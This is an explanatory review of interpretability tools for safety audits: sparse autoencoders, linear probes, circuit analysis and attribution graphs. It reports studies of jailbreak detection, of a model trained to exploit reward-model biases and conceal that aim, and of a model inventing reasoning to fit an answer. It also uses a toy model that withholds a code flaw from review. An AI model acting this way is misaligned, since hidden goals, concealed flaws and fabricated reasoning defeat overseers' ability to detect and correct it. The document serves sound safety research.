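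Appearance can still influence how researchers interpret a bad score. In the 2024 study *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest and measured how well the classifier could still make its prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, while a random mask scored 0.683. The researchers advised caution about the measure because it disagreed with another numerical measure and with their visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. They may be right to distrust a measure on which a random mask does so well, but their visual impression is poor evidence, for the reasons Adebayo and colleagues gave.

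Some developers of new methods now test whether their maps change when the model's weights are scrambled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps change greatly.

Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a model for that task. Another option is to build a classifier whose design makes its predictions easier to explain. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier of this kind, distinguished X-rays with a condition from those without it almost exactly as well as a conventional network. It averaged 0.907 across ten conditions, compared with the conventional network's 0.908, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

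## Sparse autoencoders and the simpler methods they were compared with

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a leading way to search a language model's activations for concepts after Anthropic (2023) reported good results on a very small model. Anthropic argued for them by pointing to neurons that mix unrelated concepts, such as one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. As with saliency maps, systematic comparisons with simpler methods came later, and most results were disappointing.

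### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a model's activations h into a strength z for each feature:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the feature directions f and a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss as small as possible on average:

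loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖f₁‖ + z₂‖f₂‖ + … + zₙ‖fₙ‖)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction because otherwise tiny strengths and very long directions could keep the penalty small.

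Suppose that a model's activations on the risky line of the login function are h = (4, 3, 0.4). The first number stands for "database query", the second for "text typed by the user" and the third for "leave this out of the review". The SAE has one feature for each of these, plus a "code injection" feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), which combines the first two. All four directions have length 1, λ is 1 and b is zero. These are some of the ways to rebuild h:

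| Active features | ĥ | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 4, user text 3, leave out 0.4 | (4, 3, 0.4) | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Injection 5, leave out 0.4 | (4, 3, 0.4) | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Injection 5 | (4, 3, 0) | 0.16 | 5 | 5.16 |
| Injection 4.5 | (3.6, 2.7, 0) | 0.41 | 4.5 | 4.91 |

The last row has the lowest loss that these four features allow. An encoder could produce it by computing ReLU(2×4 + 2×3 − 9.5) = 4.5 for the injection feature. The same formula gives zero for a line with only a query, (4, 0, 0), or only user text, (0, 3, 0).

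In some ways this is a good result, since one readable feature replaces a mixture. But the "leave out" signal has disappeared, because including it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. A linear probe on the third number would still detect it. The "database query" feature is also off on a line that contains a database query, because the injection feature accounts for the query with a smaller penalty. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who used the "database query" feature to search the code for queries would miss the dangerous one.

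Some later SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. This penalty doesn't shrink a feature's strength from, say, 5 to 4.5, but the SAE may still leave out a weak signal if representing it with another feature would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty.

To measure how much an SAE loses, researchers often replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the model. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5 before the swap and 0.4 after it, its prediction loss (−ln p) rises from 0.69 to 0.92. In the toy example, ĥ no longer contains the signal to leave out the flaw, so the model might report it after the swap, and an analyst would then be studying a model that behaves better than the real one.

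The features still need labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in March 2025 how researchers usually automate and score the labelling. A language model is given passages on which the feature activates strongly, moderately or not at all, and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new passages. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

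A high average score can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly every feature stands for a particular pair of words, but a few uninterpretable features do all the meaningful reconstruction. This SAE would score very well because the average counts each feature equally. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. This has a drawback for safety work, because a feature for a harmful plan should almost never be active and would therefore get little weight.

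### What Anthropic claimed in 2024

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model by training three on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. The best-known feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

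They also reported features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias, biological weapons, and security flaws and backdoors in code. They claimed that features could influence the model's behaviour as well as respond to text. People had doubted that the method could find meaningful directions in a large model, and this was strong evidence that it could.

The team warned readers not to read too much into the existence of the safety features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature for insecure code responded both to flawed code and to discussions of such flaws, so its activity on the login function would not show whether the model was representing a flaw or a discussion of one. The team called the work very preliminary and acknowledged that it had no gold-standard way to judge an SAE's quality. The features it examined most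 closely for specificity were ones it had picked because they were easy to interpret.

The SAEs were also incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35 percent, could include noise or concepts that the SAEs had missed.

About 65 percent of the largest SAE's 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million features, which lowers the share of concepts found from about 3 percent to little more than 1 percent, using Amodei's later estimate of a billion concepts. Some dead features may just have been rare, since a feature that is active once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead. Grosse's monitor for harmful plans would need features about that rare.

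### What others made of it

*Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University blog post, said the findings were "paving the way for more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the optimism after the early work on tiny models, when people hoped that a scaled-up version might solve alignment by tracing a model's moral reasoning. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

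Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, later realised that many colleagues had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety". As Marks understood it, the plan is to make an exhaustive and highly accurate list of a model's features, and to conclude that the model is safe if none of them is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues had not claimed that their list was exhaustive, and their own figures showed that it was not.

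### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could help with a practical task at least as well as a simpler method. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests, including ones that a user disguises with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals.

The study used Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests and ordinary instructions from two public datasets. The harder test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that did not appear in training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

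The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this.

The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

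The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this probe performed worse on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, much as the toy SAE discarded the "leave out" signal.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept to learn. A commenter on the forum LessWrong expanded on the second possibility, suggesting that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which overlaps almost entirely with the human one. An SAE that found this concept would correctly capture what the model represents, but would detect harmful intent less accurately than a probe trained on human labels. The model's own concept would matter to a researcher trying to predict its behaviour, but a company that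 wants to block dangerous requests needs a detector for harm as people define it.

Marks raised a different objection, that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that in hindsight they were unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a close second would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

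That reply is convincing for current SAEs. The toy safety case relies on an SAE to reveal deception, which is probably harder to represent cleanly than a harmful request. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

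### The same contest on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice for SAEs, so it helps to compare methods across many tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard ways of training a classifier on the raw activations.

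When many methods are compared on many tasks, an SAE probe will sometimes come first by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then evaluates it on test data. They compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

When training data were plentiful, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly. The team had expected SAEs to be more helpful in difficult conditions, so it tried three:

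- **Few examples.** Training sets ranged from 1,024 examples down to two, and the SAEs gave no average improvement at any size.
- **Unbalanced examples.** One answer made up as little as 5 percent of the data, again with no improvement.
- **Wrong labels.** The team flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data are unreliable in this case, so it compared one SAE probe directly with a standard one, and the SAE probe had no meaningful advantage.

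The team also changed the test prompts for eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The standard probe generally performed better on the changed prompts.

These results agree with DeepMind's, although the two studies are not fully independent. Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B and DeepMind's SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

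SAEs may do better at other jobs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the study of 113 tasks, states that a future kind of SAE could prove useful, but distinguishes this from the belief that current ones are great.

### Random networks and repeated training

Researchers have applied a version of Adebayo and colleagues' weight test to SAEs by training the SAEs on language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so a good measure of SAE quality should give clearly worse scores to these SAEs than to SAEs trained on a trained model. Common measures, averaged over many features, often did not show whether an SAE had found anything the model had learned.

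One possible explanation is that the features come from the text. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the word "bridge", so an SAE can find a "bridge" feature and a language model can label it correctly. Yona and Greenfeld raised a similar possibility for saliency maps. Some features from trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but a high interpretability score is not enough to show that a particular feature does. Researchers need to compare the score with scores for features from a random network.

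SAE features can also differ between training runs because training starts from random numbers. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes, along with dead and duplicated features. In the toy example, one run might produce the "code injection" feature and another only "database query" and "user text". Neither set is simply wrong, because both describe the activations.

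Instability is more serious here than it was for the chest X-rays because only the SAE changes and the model under examination stays the same, whereas Arun and colleagues retrained the classifier itself. If a company reports that it found no suspicious features, reviewers should ask whether it would have found the same with a second SAE. Barez and colleagues also raise theoretical doubts about whether the data determine a unique set of features.

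### Finding things nobody thought to look for

Defenders of SAEs can accept all the probing results and still argue that probing is the wrong test. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal a problem nobody had imagined.

In DeepMind's experiment, the researchers examined the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before running the final comparison, and thought they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the published results understate how useful the SAE was.

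Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries without an SAE. They applied an ordinary probe to a large collection of text and read the passages with the highest scores. If the probe had learned to detect question marks, those passages would be full of them. Some of the SAE's apparent advantage came from researchers looking at examples.

A simpler method also did well in the Anthropic experiment that Amodei had cited, in which teams looked for a planted flaw. Marks, who worked on the experiment, reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative to the SAE. It searches the training data and needs no access to the model's activations. Semantic search is less helpful if a company cannot search all of its training data or if the flaw did not come from any obvious set of documents.

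Marks thinks only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering unexpected problems, and that more of it comes from cases where people know what they want to remove or monitor but cannot collect examples that isolate it. Marks's group had a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies. The group removed that reliance by switching off SAE features related to gender, without any data labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

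Kantamneni and colleagues found a small benefit of this kind. One of their probes was meant to detect the phrase "living room" and had to work on sentences in another language. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the probe's score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On another task the gain was 0.052. An ordinary probe can't be pruned this way because it has no labelled parts.

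A commenter asked Marks whether there would be a shortage of suitable examples, given how much effort developers could put into creating them. The shortage does arise in Grosse's safety case. SAEs can be trained without labels, but that is little help there because, as Goldowsky-Dill pointed out, the behaviour is also missing from the ordinary conversations used to train an SAE.

### The return to neurons

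Researchers originally trained SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2026 several groups argued that this problem had been overstated. If they are right, developers could get label-free features directly from the model, without the compute needed to train an SAE or the errors in its reconstruction.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation with as few active units as an SAE needs. There is similar evidence about transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only a layer's strongest neurons, counts each as two features (one for positive and one for negative values), and concludes that many transcoder features are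 "neurons in disguise".

An ordinary model's true features are not known, so *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a model whose true features are. A transcoder's features matched them about 53 percent more closely than an SAE's did, by a standard measure of how well two directions line up. The result shows that an SAE can rebuild activations while recovering the underlying features less well than a close alternative, though a purpose-built model may be unlike an ordinary one.

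Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the boldest argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In 2019, Cammarata helped find a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. The circuit persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car.

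Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative values separately, about 90 percent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models explain part of that change, and the definition of a job explains another part. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew naturally from one idea to the next, but a stricter judge might count several. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentage depends on the thresholds, and especially on how many weak activations one includes.

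*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, provides firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given short descriptions of neurons, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however. A passage that activates a neuron for Colorado is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage that activates a neuron for the Rocky Mountains.

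Tigges and colleagues also found that the more strongly a neuron responds, the more the model depends on it and the better its description fits. This is encouraging for understanding ordinary behaviour, but a safety team would also have to worry about weak activations, since a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few rare inputs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so the company has both a scientific and a commercial interest in the research.

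Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached compatible conclusions in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

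*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output. Without labelled examples, these neurons generally did better than a keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, partly because each neuron could be compared with its counterpart in the original model.

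This makes neurons an alternative to SAEs for the use that SAE defenders consider most important. Neurons need no labels either, and they are part of the model, so two teams examining the same model have the same set of neurons. The teams may still describe those neurons differently or choose different ones to monitor.

### Using SAEs for leads

SAEs remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variety in June, and the company has examined SAE features in audits before releasing models. But decomposing a model completely has become a less central goal for the company. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team spent years working towards that goal and has now shifted substantially towards problems that affect safety work within 6 to 18 months.

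The evidence supports using an SAE to suggest explanations that a team can check another way, as DeepMind did with the question marks. A team that already has good labelled examples should start with a linear probe. A team without them should try searching the data and examining individual neurons before training an SAE.

An SAE search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In the toy safety case, the company would have to show that a hidden goal would be strong enough to survive the sparsity penalty and that no other feature would absorb it. Test models with planted goals can provide some of that evidence, but the company would need to repeat the search with several separately trained SAEs and report how often each missed the goal.

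## Circuit analysis and how much of a model's behaviour it explains

Even a complete list of features would not show how a model uses them. For example, a "code injection" feature could be active when the model reads the login function, but something else could cause the model not to report the flaw. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and the connections between those parts. They have worked out several circuits in detail, mostly for short, tidy tasks, but it is hard to tell how much of the model's computation a circuit captures.

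### Swapping activations between two sentences

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences about two people. In a typical example, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

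The model gives every possible next token a score. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

To find the parts responsible, they needed a second input that lacked the crucial information. They used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but swapped in one part's activations from the second sentence:

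effect of the part = normal margin − margin after the swap

A large effect means the part carried information the model needed. Here the parts were GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John". A third group, the "name movers", attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

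Finally, Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit was sufficient alone. They replaced the activations of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The margin fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. However, they left the model's other main components, its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, running normally. The model could not do the task without most of those layers, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

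### Backup parts

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they switched off all the name mover heads, but the margin fell by only 5 percent because other heads, which do not normally do this job, took over.

Backup mechanisms complicate any safety argument based on switching off parts of a model. If sabotage continued after researchers deactivated the "harmful plan" feature in Grosse's sketch, they might conclude that the feature was irrelevant, even though the model had been using it before a backup replaced it.

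Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit included everything relevant, performance should fall by about the same amount in both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the removals that would produce the largest gap, they found one of 3.09, almost as large as the original margin.

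A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and some others, did at least as well on the sufficiency test, with a gap of only 0.1. Researchers relying on that test alone would have had no reason to look for the missing heads.

The circuit did support a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 percent to 23 percent, while an extra mention of "John" did not raise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result is good evidence that they found something the model uses.

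Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. They caution that parts of the model outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

### Scores that depend on the test

The 87 percent figure depends on choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Instead of replacing activations with an average, they could have used zeros or values from one other sentence. They could also have cut individual connections instead of whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

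A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit, some setups gave scores above 100 percent and others gave scores below zero. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong name than the full model does, and a negative score means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

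The result also depended on whether the margins were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Real scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average could hide many cases that the circuit did not explain.

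Part of the disagreement arises because different replacements remove different information. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that the next word should be a name, whereas zeros destroy it, so the circuit must also include the parts that compute it. Miller and colleagues showed how this choice affects results in tiny models compiled from known programs. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss parts of the correct circuits because the reference circuits were based on zeros, while the searches used values from other inputs. When both used the same type of replacement, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

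A company could address that problem by stating exactly what its test replaced and why. A harder problem is that the worse of two equal-sized circuits can get the better faithfulness score, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They counted a circuit as better if it more often reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found for language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

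This is probably because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can score well because it works on these unusual inputs, rather than because the model normally works that way. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

The team also used InterpBench, a benchmark of small models whose circuits are known. On one of its tasks, a test that replaced activations with zeros misranked the known circuit and an altered version in 71.7 percent of comparisons. Ordinary replacements gave much better results, and the team's own measure of a better circuit also relies on replacing activations. But a search that optimises a faulty score will find circuits that score well because of those faults, so more computing power would not fix the problem.

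### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function known as XOR. It could check for "either input, but not both". It could also check for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give identical outputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which one it uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as an arrangement of logic gates. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, yet all met the usual standards.

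The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the team increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which have to learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

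They also defend having several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and both are useful. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, it may not need to be the only one. This argument is reasonable for steering a model, but it helps less when a company wants to rule something out, because one valid circuit might contain no sign of deception while another does.

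Separately trained networks can also differ internally, even when they behave the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that had all learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A company that retrains a model would therefore need to check the model's circuits again.

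Sometimes the differences between circuits are superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input examples can produce circuits with different parts that carry out the same computation. A single circuit can also combine different mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles in different ways, and standard methods returned one circuit for both. If a model usually reviews code honestly but occasionally hides a flaw, a circuit found across all its reviews could blend the two mechanisms.

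*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. It also finds that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next.

### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model chose a single token in response to a single prompt, instead of finding one circuit for a whole task. The result is called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

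The team first builds a replacement model by training transcoders to imitate the original model's MLP layers, using features that people can often interpret, and keeping the original attention layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

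Half is too low for a reliable explanation, so the team corrects the replacement for each prompt. If a layer's real output is 5 and the transcoder produces 4.5, an "error node" supplies the missing 0.5, which nobody can interpret. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is built in, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

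The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of a link from one feature to another is:

link strength = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, and longer prompts produce more. The team removes the least influential nodes, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by about 20 percent. Researchers then group related features by hand.

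### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It produced "Austin", which it could have done by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, one path ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". Another path linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

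Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The team then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

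The tests were less demanding than they might seem, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. They did label and group the features before measuring the effects, which left less room for wishful interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but effects many layers later much less well.

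### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying.

Some of the failures matter to safety teams. In one, a user asked for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Transcoders work worst on text unlike their training data, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such text.

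The graphs also fail to explain attention patterns, because they take them as given from the original model. They show what information moved between tokens but not why. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer back to the "B" in the prompt without explaining how the model selected the correct option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

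### Automation and harder tasks

A trained analyst may spot the key mechanism in a good graph within ten minutes, and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Each graph covers one token, so tracing every token of a 1,000-token code review at that rate would take at least 1,000 hours.

Automation could remove much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave feature descriptions to a language model and had it group the features. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The team then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used another model to pick out the interesting ones for people to review. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also automated the descriptions, and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that made a Llama model give harmful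 advice.

These tools reduce the work of reading graphs, but they cannot recover what the replacement model left out. They are also difficult to evaluate on well-known circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 described the indirect object circuit from memory and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may only be repeating published descriptions. Tests on models with known but unpublished circuits would avoid this problem.

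*MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, also checks whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether a random circuit of the same size works less well. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a shared software toolkit, reports several such measures separately because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

Researchers have made less progress on long, realistic tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that hallucinate parts of web pages, notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent acts over many steps, and each action changes its next input.

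### One prompt and everything else

The claim that a model has no hidden goal applies to every prompt the model might receive. An attribution graph describes how the model produced one token on one prompt, so even a perfect graph would leave nearly all of the claim untested. To generalise from such graphs, a company would have to show that the prompts it traced included the situations in which a hidden goal would affect the model's behaviour.

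Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. They write that in a safety case, finding no problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe.

As a rough calculation, suppose again that 10 in every 100 models have a hidden goal, and that a search with attribution graphs catches a quarter of them with no false alarms. A model that passes still has about a 7.7 percent chance of having a hidden goal, down from 10 percent. The quarter is the share of prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying explanations, not a measured detection rate, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower.

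### Questions that one graph can answer

Many questions in an investigation are about a single event, and a local explanation may be enough to answer them. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and others had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training. The model had also learned to conceal this aim when asked about it. Features related to the biases were active whenever the model was in a conversation, whatever the subject.

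The graphs helped separate two causes of similar behaviour. When the model added an unrequested rhyme to a poem, the bias features played a large part, and suppressing them cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. When it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features. Training had apparently made suggesting chocolate a habit, largely separate from the model's hidden aim. A tester who saw only the two answers could not have told these causes apart. The researchers already knew about the aim, so the example is better evidence that graphs can explain a hidden aim than that they can find one.

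Researchers can also use graphs to check a model's account of its own reasoning. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result to fit. They confirmed this with a separate experiment on the prompt.

Researchers can often test a hypothesis like this with simpler tools, such as probes, once they have thought of it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the hypothesis is usually the hard part, and that attribution graphs help because researchers can explore them without a fixed hypothesis. Anthropic later used these graphs to investigate particular behaviours in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

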